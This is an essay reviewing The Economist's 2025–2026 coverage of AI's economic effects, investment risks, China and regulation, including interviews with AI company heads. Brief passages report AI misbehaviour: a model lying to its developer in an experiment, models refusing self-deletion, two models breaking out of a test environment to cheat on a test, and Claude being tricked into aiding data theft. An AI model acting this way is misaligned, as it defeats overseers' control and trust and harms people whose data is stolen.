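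The job figures had problems too. A companion article, summarised by Wladawsky-Berger (2026), reported that employment had risen by about 30% among project managers and information-security experts and fallen by 13% among insurance-claims clerks. *Fact checking an AI optimist article in The Economist*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that The Economist gave no baseline. Computer and mathematical jobs, for instance, grew by 9.8% between 2022 and 2025, but they had grown by 20.5% between 2016 and 2019. The article also claimed a 21% rise in paralegals, while annual official data showed a 2.6% fall. The Economist told the post's author that it had used six-month averages of monthly survey data, which might explain the gap, but the gap is wide enough to cast doubt on both figures.

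By May The Economist was more worried. The headline of its leader, *Prepare for an AI jobs apocalypse* (2026), was more frightening than the text, and the line underneath was "It is not here yet". The paper still saw no evidence that AI was destroying many jobs, but the models were improving so fast that it thought dismissing the fear would be rash.

The leader's main comparison was with the "China shock". Perhaps 2m Americans lost their jobs between 1999 and 2011 because China joined the world trading system. That is no more than are laid off in America in a typical month, yet the losses helped elect Donald Trump and led to the highest tariffs since the 1930s. So a political backlash doesn't require mass unemployment. The white-collar workers whom AI threatens also have more political clout than factory workers did. But the paper had argued in January that these workers would find new jobs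 more easily, because they were spread around the country instead of living in company towns. That weakens the comparison, though it is hard to say by how much.

The Economist then rejected remedies it saw as attempts to slow AI down, including pressure on firms not to lay people off, levies on data centres, and a shift in taxes from labour to capital. It preferred to let the technology spread and tax the windfall, through levies on land, natural resources and profits above a normal return. It thought the case for inheritance taxes was stronger than ever. For workers, it backed public wage insurance, which cushions the fall in income after someone loses a job, and Danish-style help with finding and training for a new one. Despite its free-market stance, it allowed that some public ownership of AI firms might be the best way for America to share the gains.

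The Economist admitted that it is hard to persuade angry voters to accept such reforms. It also warned that governments will act too late if they wait for conclusive evidence before building a safety-net. In April 2023 it had wanted plausible evidence of existential risk before the strongest safety measures. The difference is partly defensible, since the paper thought wage insurance and better taxes worth having even without AI. But it had accepted that damage can occur before the evidence is conclusive, and that applies at least as well to irreversible disasters.

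The Economist was optimistic again in September. Slashdot's *The Jobs Apocalypse Is Postponed. An AI Jobs Boom Is Here* (2026) quotes the newspaper's estimate that AI had created about 1m American jobs, against roughly 200,000 lay-offs attributed to AI since mid-2023. According to the newspaper, the new jobs also appeared to outweigh weaker hiring in back offices. Many of them, however, are in building data centres and power plants, and will end when construction is finished.

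Lay-offs may also be the wrong measure, since firms can shed jobs by hiring less. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found 1.5m fewer white-collar jobs in America than pre-pandemic trends would suggest, mostly because of reduced hiring. The report put the fall in white-collar employment since April 2023 at about 700,000, which is hard to reconcile with The Economist's rise of 3m unless the two define white-collar work differently. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring spree may explain part of the shortfall.

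Young people are a good test, because they suffer first when firms stop hiring. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues had earlier found falling employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. Both findings could be right if the young people who miss out on such jobs take others. The Economist was therefore right that there was no apocalypse, but its comparison of jobs created with lay-offs made things look better than they were.

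### The quarrel with Daron Acemoglu

Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, is one of the best-known sceptics about AI and growth. *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* (Harford, 2025) contrasts Acemoglu's estimate of an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth a year with Epoch AI's 20% or more. In *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*, Acemoglu told Lichtenberg (2026) that AI would raise productivity by only about 0.55% over the next decade.

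Acemoglu's estimate is the share of tasks that firms can profitably automate multiplied by the average saving on each. He puts the share at about 5%, so a gain of 0.55% implies a saving of 11%. If the share were 30% and the saving 30%, the gain would be 9%. The Economist's best criticism, from July 2025, was that the 5% figure rested partly on research done in 2023, when AI could do much less.

The Economist's criticism of Acemoglu on August 17th 2026 was more personal, with a headline calling him "oddly unconvincing". According to Ozturk, in *The Economist versus Acemoglu*, the article acknowledged that he was a formidable and generous scholar, then attacked both his famous 2001 paper on colonial institutions and his more recent work on politics and AI. Acemoglu wants "pro-worker AI", which would help people do new things instead of replacing them. The Economist found this idea attractive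 but self-evident. It published his reply four days later.

The 2001 paper used death rates among European settlers to argue that good institutions cause prosperity. Mindel (2026), in *Extraordinary Machine*, takes Acemoglu's side in the quarrel but agrees that the data are poor. The poor data may be a fair reason to question Acemoglu's standing, but they have no bearing on how many tasks AI can do.

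Alberto Garzón, in Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers’ Interests Is Heresy* (2026), thinks the real cause of the attack was Acemoglu's proposal to strengthen the working class. That explanation is too broad, because three months earlier The Economist had called for wage insurance and taxes to stop a capital-owning elite from entrenching itself. Jacobin's own summary of Garzón's article also calls Acemoglu's proposals "all too vague", which was one of The Economist's complaints.

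Garzón's history is much better than the guess about motives. The economist David Ricardo first assumed that workers displaced by machines would find new work, but concluded in 1821 that machinery was often very harmful to them. Acemoglu's figures show that the real wages of handloom weavers fell by at least a quarter, and the weavers could not move into the new industries. Mechanised textiles made the world richer, as The Economist says, but the gains came too late to help the weavers.

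The important disagreement is over whether governments should steer the technology or let it develop and compensate the losers. Ozturk asks why, if pro-worker AI is so obviously desirable, taxes and corporate incentives so often favour automation. The Economist needs to answer this, because a tax system that favours machines already steers the technology. But Acemoglu needs to explain how an official would distinguish pro-worker AI from AI that replaces workers, when the same coding assistant can help one programmer and replace another.

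The Economist has the better argument about the size of the gains. Acemoglu's figures have also become harder to reconcile. Guggenheim (2026) reports in *AI’s Economic Reckoning* that Acemoglu now thinks AI will probably displace 10% of jobs within a decade, even though he estimates that it can profitably do only 5% of tasks.

### The $3trn bet

If Acemoglu is right about productivity, many investors are mistaken. The Economist considered that possibility in a September 2025 leader, *What if the AI investment boom faces a chill that shocks markets*. America's large tech firms were about to spend nearly $400bn on AI infrastructure in one year, and analysts expected worldwide spending on data centres to pass $3trn by the end of 2028. The Economist argued that many investors would lose money even if the technology worked, because nobody knew which companies would win.

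*What if the AI bubble bursts*, a companion article in The Economist, put the annual AI revenue of the West's leading firms at $50bn, less than 2% of the $2.9trn that Morgan Stanley expected the world to spend on new data centres between 2025 and 2028. The comparison is a little unfair because it sets one year's revenue against four years' investment, but four years of revenue at the same rate would still be only about 7%.

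A crash would reach the wider economy in three main ways:

- Companies would build fewer data centres. By one estimate, the AI boom had supplied 40% of America's growth over the previous year. Estevao (2026), in *AI Can Lift Global Growth*, also judged that growth would have been markedly weaker without AI.
- Shareholders would spend less. Shares made up about 30% of American households' net worth, against 26% at the peak of the dotcom bubble, and consumer spending falls by about 14 cents for every dollar of lost wealth. A $5trn loss would therefore cut spending by about $700bn, or a little over 2% of America's GDP.
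- Lenders could suffer losses and stop lending, as British banks did after the railway bust of the 1860s.

The Economist was least worried about the lenders, because much of the money came from the profits of very rich companies, which accounted for only 2% of the investment-grade bond market. It was more worried about what a crash would leave behind. More than half of the AI spending went on servers and chips that would be obsolete within a few years, whereas Britain still uses its Victorian railways. The paper compared the boom with ten historical bubbles, using a method it called rough and ready, and found that only the three giant railway busts of the 19th century looked worse.

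Revenue has since grown much faster than the sceptics expected. In its May 2026 leader on jobs, The Economist reported that Anthropic alone would reach annualised revenue of $50bn by the end of June, as much as it had reported for all the leading Western firms together the previous September.

The financing, however, has become riskier. Fortune (2026) put AI's share of investment-grade bond issuance at nearly half, and its share of venture capital at 87%. The bond figure covers new debt rather than the whole stock, so it doesn't contradict the earlier 2%, but it shows how fast that 2% could stop being reassuring. Axios' *The AI boom's historical warning* (2026) reported that in June the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, likened the boom to those in canals, railways and the internet. Zhang Tao, an official at the bank, warned that a correction could unwind faster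 than past banking crises because so much of the money comes through hedge funds and private lenders, which are less strictly supervised. *AI and the global economy* (2026), a bulletin the bank published in July, described the surge as increasingly financed by debt and its productivity payoff as uncertain. The Economist was right when it said in September 2025 that financing could get riskier as the boom spread.

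### China

Countries as well as companies are racing to develop AI. The July 2025 newsletter said that if the first company or country to reach superintelligence would gain an unassailable lead, nobody could risk being too cautious. The Economist used much the same reasoning in January 2026, when it dismissed a worldwide pause as a fantasy.

DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, shook American tech shares in January 2025 with a cheap and very capable open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. By July The Economist was using DeepSeek as its example of progress that would have amazed someone in 2015. In its September leader on the AI boom, it noted that early adopters were turning to smaller models, and that the world might need less computing capacity than investors thought.

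This would also matter for export controls. America began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in 2022, but the policy works only while good AI needs a lot of those chips, and America can't use it to withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. But if explosive growth is possible at all, it will take an enormous amount of computing power, so a country would want to keep chips from a rival.

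In April 2026 The Economist (2026) ran an article headlined "Why China's government worries about AI", and its May leader reported that China was urging companies to adopt AI without laying off workers. The paper thought this policy was wrong because it slows the technology down. But the policy means China's government is already giving up some speed for stability, which makes an agreement to slow down seem a little less far-fetched than the paper had suggested in January.

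## Interviews with the heads of AI companies and the case for oversight, 2025 to 2026

In February 2025 Minton Beddoes interviewed Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis together in Paris, the day after Vice-President J.D. Vance gave a combative speech at the AI summit there. She said it was like having the Beatles and the Rolling Stones in the same place. Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its founders were OpenAI employees who left because they doubted that company's commitment to safety. Hassabis, a Nobel laureate, runs Google DeepMind.

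*Letters #314/315* (Gee, 2026) includes a transcript in which Amodei expected that by 2026 or 2027 a model would be able to do anything a person can do remotely, at the level of a Nobel laureate in many fields. Hassabis was more cautious and gave a 50% chance of AGI within five years. His reason was that no system could yet have worked out general relativity from what Einstein knew, or invented a game as beautiful as Go.

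Minton Beddoes asked Hassabis and Amodei whether they worried about ending up like Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb. Hassabis said he worried all the time. He wanted an international research centre, like CERN, for the last steps towards AGI, and an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Amodei said almost every decision felt balanced on the edge of a knife. He said that if companies like his built too slowly, authoritarian countries could win, and if they built too fast, they could lose control of their own systems.

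Minton Beddoes then pointed out that the United Nations came only after a world war, and asked whether people would need a disaster before they changed their minds about AI. Amodei hoped that laboratory evidence would be enough. In one experiment, Anthropic trained a model to be friendly and then told it that Anthropic was secretly evil, and the model started lying to the company. But he thought the world would need evidence ten times stronger, which might not exist. Near the end she gave her own view that the risks were "important and perhaps underplayed right now".

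### Davos and the timelines

The three met again at the World Economic Forum in Davos in the week of January 19th 2026, for a session called "The Day After AGI". Minton Beddoes's husband, Sebastian Mallaby, published *The Infinity Machine*, a biography of Hassabis, the same year, and nobody mentioned the book during the session.

Minton Beddoes began by asking whether they stood by their forecasts, and both more or less did, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. Amodei said some of Anthropic's engineers no longer wrote code and only edited the model's output. He thought models might be six to 12 months from doing most or all of a software engineer's work, and he expected such models to speed up work on the next generation. Making chips and training models would still take time, but he found it hard to see how the whole process could take longer than a few years.

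Hassabis kept his forecast of the end of the decade. He said coding and mathematics were easier to automate because answers are easy to check, whereas a chemist may have to make a compound and test it. He also thought AI could solve problems but couldn't yet come up with the important questions. Robots would add further delay, because hardware takes time to build and test.

Minton Beddoes called this loop, in which AI builds better AI, the crux. If the loop closes, the first company to get there might win everything. Otherwise, AI could be a normal technology, where latecomers catch up. Hassabis said AI definitely wouldn't be a normal technology, but that nobody knew whether the loop would close fully.

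Minton Beddoes could have pressed Amodei harder on his forecast. In Paris he had said that he was on track if AI was making AI development 50% to 100% more productive by the end of 2025, and that Hassabis was more likely to be right if progress was much slower. That deadline had just passed, but she didn't ask him how much productivity had increased.

### Jobs and the backlash

Amodei had predicted that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within one to five years. Minton Beddoes was sceptical. She said the studies she had read, and The Economist had written about, attributed the rise in American unemployment to over-hiring after the pandemic. Companies were if anything hiring people to build AI, she said.

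Hassabis mostly agreed with her about the near term. He expected some disruption to internships and junior jobs that year, but thought new and perhaps more meaningful jobs would appear. He said he would tell students to become extremely good with AI tools, which might serve them better than an internship. After AGI, he said, the world would be in uncharted territory.

Amodei stood by his forecast and could foresee Anthropic needing fewer junior and mid-level employees. He accepted that labour markets adapt, as they did when farm workers moved into factories and then offices, but feared that AI would improve faster than people could move into new jobs. Harari had raised a similar worry with Minton Beddoes in 2023.

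She also said that governments had done too little for the losers from globalisation in the 1990s, and that the public had turned against it. She asked whether the same could happen to AI. Hassabis said it could, and that the industry needed to show more unequivocal benefits, such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. The Economist built its May leader on jobs around a very similar comparison.

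### "You could just slow down"

Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace might be better for society, but that it would require co-ordination. Amodei said he preferred Hassabis's timeline to his own and asked rhetorically why they couldn't slow down to match it. Minton Beddoes said, "Well, you could just slow down."

Amodei replied that America's adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. His solution was to stop selling them chips. The race would then be between him and Hassabis, and he was very confident that the two of them could work it out.

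Minton Beddoes put to him the Trump administration's argument that selling chips to China ties the country to American suppliers. He compared such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea because Boeing had made the casings. The analogy works only for someone who already thinks AI is that dangerous, which is the point in dispute.

The plan has other problems. Two friendly companies could slow down more easily than two hostile countries, but OpenAI, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI weren't on the stage. A month later, at a summit in Delhi, India's prime minister encouraged the assembled AI bosses to hold hands. Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI, standing next to each other, refused, as The Economist's briefing *Accelerate like hell* (2026) recounts. Chip controls might provide more time, but somebody would still have to persuade the companies' bosses to use it for safety.

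Minton Beddoes was no more hopeful about institutions. She said a CERN-like organisation was "a million years from where we are", though in 2023 The Economist had itself suggested a version of one to study risks.

She also asked whether evidence that models could deceive people had made either man more worried about an all-powerful, malign AI. Amodei said Anthropic was documenting bad behaviour and trying to correct it by looking inside the models to see why they act as they do. He rejected the view that disaster was inevitable or even the most likely outcome, but thought something could go wrong if everyone raced without guardrails. Hassabis called safety a very tractable problem "if we have the time and space".

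Both men had just explained why they might not have the time. Their optimism depended on co-operation that neither could promise, and neither gave odds. Minton Beddoes returned to this in her last exchange with Hassabis. When he said it would be better for the world if AGI took longer, she told them, "Well, you guys could do something about that."

### The quarrel with the Pentagon

The Economist had described the same trap in *Artificially incautious*, a July 2025 briefing. Each lab believed others would press ahead if it paused, so none did. Safety features that make a model slower or more expensive can help a rival without them take the lead. The briefing cited a Future of Life Institute report card, which found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were making meaningful efforts to assess large-scale risks from their models.

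The Economist took up the subject in an early March 2026 leader, *The squabble between America's government and Anthropic*, also titled "AI danger gets real". The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for all legal purposes. Amodei refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. President Donald Trump gave federal agencies six months to stop using the company's products, and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label previously reserved for foreign firms.

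The Economist was due to interview Amodei on March 4th for The Insider, but the leak of his angry memo to staff derailed the plan. Anthropic sponsors the Insider shows, as The Economist disclosed in the leader.

The leader's main argument was that punishing a company for raising concerns encourages others to keep quiet. OpenAI had already signed a deal with the Pentagon on terms closer to what the Pentagon wanted. Anthropic itself had weakened its safety policy and, according to *Accelerate like hell*, now promised only not to be the first to sell potentially dangerous models.

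The Economist thought this made a disaster more likely and gave examples to show that the dangers were real. Hackers had tricked Claude into helping them steal 150 gigabytes of Mexican government data. Researchers had found that AI could help design ricin-like poisons that ordinary checks would miss.

The Economist's briefing was more careful than its leader. It added that the researchers who studied the poisons had proposed a fix, and that Anthropic rated the risk of its models sabotaging its work as very low, though others disagreed. The leader also stated that many models, when asked to delete themselves, recognise a test and refuse, but the briefing said only that they recognise a test. The Mexican theft is good evidence that criminals can misuse AI, but it provides very little evidence about whether AI will stop obeying people.

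Despite its alarm, The Economist asked little of governments in the leader. It faulted America for not setting clear rules on how the military would use AI, and wished that America and China would agree on global standards. It concluded that the best hope might be a small disaster, more like the accident at Three Mile Island than Chernobyl, to frighten both countries into acting, but ended by saying, "Alas, action is unlikely to come until it's too late." Hoping for a small disaster is hardly a plan, because nobody can choose its size.

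Hegseth carried out his threat. In September a divided federal appeals court upheld the designation, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

### The Mythos moment

The Economist made further proposals in a leader six weeks later. On April 7th Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company gave it to only about 50 big firms, to help them strengthen their defences. America's treasury secretary summoned the biggest banks for urgent talks. Political Wire's *America Wakes Up to AI’s Dangerous Power* (2026) paired the leader with a Financial Times report that international financial officials feared for the world's banking system.

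The Economist said in its leader *America wakes up to AI's dangerous power* (2026) that a laissez-faire approach was "no longer politically tenable or strategically wise". Voters were turning against AI, and seven in ten Americans thought it would hurt job opportunities. The paper described five men as having almost godlike command over the technology and compared them with Rockefeller and Ford, whose industries the government eventually tamed. But it warned that debates which once took decades now had to finish in months.

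The Economist argued that nationalisation wouldn't work because engineers can change jobs and anyone can buy computing power. It outlined a two-step scheme. Vetted users would get the most powerful models first. Then, before a company could sell a model widely, the government could demand a certificate from industry-led bodies that had tested it for different uses. This would avoid the long process of creating a new regulator.

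The Economist acknowledged that the scheme would help the biggest AI companies, slow the spread of benefits and leave firms that lacked early access exposed. It said the scheme would also invite lobbying of an administration it called the most openly corrupt in modern American history. It added that nobody knew how to apply the rules to open-source models, which were only months behind the leading ones.

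That last problem is less serious for hacking than for other dangers. If defenders get a model a few months before attackers have a similar one, they can use that time to repair their software. A head start helps much less against a model that can help someone design a virus, because people are harder to protect than software. It doesn't help at all against a model that won't obey its makers, because they always use it first.

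The Economist said that safety would eventually require international co-operation, "starting with China", and that governments needed to think urgently about jobs and a tax system that favours labour. The following month, in its leader on jobs, it rejected shifting taxes from labour to capital, the most obvious way to create such a tax system.

### Ninety minutes with Elon Musk

On July 23rd 2026 The Economist released a 90-minute Insider interview with Elon Musk, which Minton Beddoes had recorded that Monday at a Tesla factory in Texas. Musk runs Tesla and SpaceX, which now owns xAI.

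In *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), the AI part of The Economist's interview, Musk says AI may exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years. Minton Beddoes asks whether people will still be in control in ten years. Musk thinks this is unlikely because, he says, nobody would expect chimpanzees to be in charge of humans. He thinks the most likely outcome is an "age of amazing abundance" in which people can have anything they can think of.

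She reminded him that he used to sound worried and had put the chance of killer robots wiping out humanity at 10-20%. She asked whether he had changed his mind. He said the risk was not zero, but he had decided to look on the bright side because he couldn't see any way to stop AI. He added that even if there were a stop button, perhaps nobody should press it. When she raised the 10-20% estimate again, he talked about the heat death of the universe.

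Minton Beddoes replied that ten years was not very long, and asked whether Musk would board one of his own rockets if it had a 10-20% chance of blowing up and killing him. "Yes, but you can't do anything about it," he said. It was her best question of the interview, because it turned an abstract probability into a decision. A passenger can refuse to board a rocket, but Musk's odds apply to everyone on Earth, and most people have no say in whether he builds AI.

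He then said he had helped to found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, but OpenAI and its offshoot Anthropic had sped up AI development. Every option seemed to lead to acceleration, he said, so he could either be sad about it or join the club. She replied, "Well, you've certainly joined the club."

Musk told Minton Beddoes that people want money for goods and services, so it will stop mattering once machines make more of both than anyone can use. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Elon Musk’s vision of a post-money future got mocked*, reports that the investor Vinod Khosla accepted the prediction for 2036 "only if the politics permits". This condition is important because the robots would still have owners, even if they could feed everyone. Musk did suggest large-scale redistribution, with governments sending people cheques, according to The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*.

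Hassabis had recently suggested that America's government set up a self-regulatory body through which the industry would test its own models. Musk proposed a system that would also include China. Leading labs would get a week or two to inspect one another's models before release, and would report dangers to Washington and Beijing. *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) explains that governments would act only if a company wasn't dealing with a problem that somebody had flagged. Musk thought officials lacked the technical knowledge to judge a model.

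Minton Beddoes asked when this should start, and he said "immediately". She also asked how it could work when some of the bosses so plainly disliked each other. Musk, who had lost a court battle with Altman, said they would talk if they had to.

The labs could build on the Frontier Model Forum. Six big companies already used it to share information about threats, but they didn't show one another unreleased models, and xAI was not a member, Quiroz-Gutierrez notes.

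### Does the paper answer him?

The Economist's leader that week, *Should you be afraid of Elon Musk?* (2026), called Musk's plan "flimsy and self-serving" because it would leave a few people like him in charge of a technology that he expects to decide humanity's future. It accused him of a "dangerous fatalism" that might persuade others not to get involved and would leave him freer to build AI without proper oversight.

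The Economist was equally skeptical of the idea that money would become obsolete, since some things, such as the "Mona Lisa" and Manhattan penthouses, would remain scarce. It also asked who would finance the robots if savings were about to become worthless, and how society would get through the upheaval before abundance arrived.

It is fair to call Musk's plan "self-serving", because he told Minton Beddoes that Anthropic was the leader in AI, and a company that is behind has the most to gain from a week with its rivals' best models. "Flimsy" is also fair, since labs that all want to release quickly have a reason to go easy on one another. But The Economist's own scheme from April also relied on the industry to test its models. The main difference was that under it the government could block the sale of a model that had no certificate. Musk's plan was better in one respect, because it included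 China from the beginning.

The leader doesn't really answer Musk's claim that AI cannot be stopped. It describes the harm that fatalism does and suggests a motive for it, but neither shows that Musk is wrong. It also doesn't explain how anyone would stop a race among several companies and two superpowers. The Economist had called a worldwide pause a fantasy in January, so it could hardly have claimed that stopping was easy, and its March leader had ended on a note as fatalistic as anything Musk said.

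Musk's own proposal offered a better answer. He wants labs to hold back each new model for a week or two, and governments to step in when a company ignores a danger. If labs and governments can do that, they can presumably hold back a dangerous model for longer. Even if AI cannot be stopped, it may be possible to slow it down or make it safer, and The Economist needed only this weaker claim to justify oversight.

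News that week illustrated the case for oversight: two OpenAI models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on a test. Rules on how labs contain their models wouldn't require anyone to stop developing AI.

In September The Economist took up the question Musk had dismissed, whether a pause was feasible. Its AI writer, Alex Hern, discussed it in the podcast episode *The end of the world is AI?* on September 16th. The accompanying article, published the day before, had a headline to the effect that making AI safer was not impossible but agreeing to do so might be.
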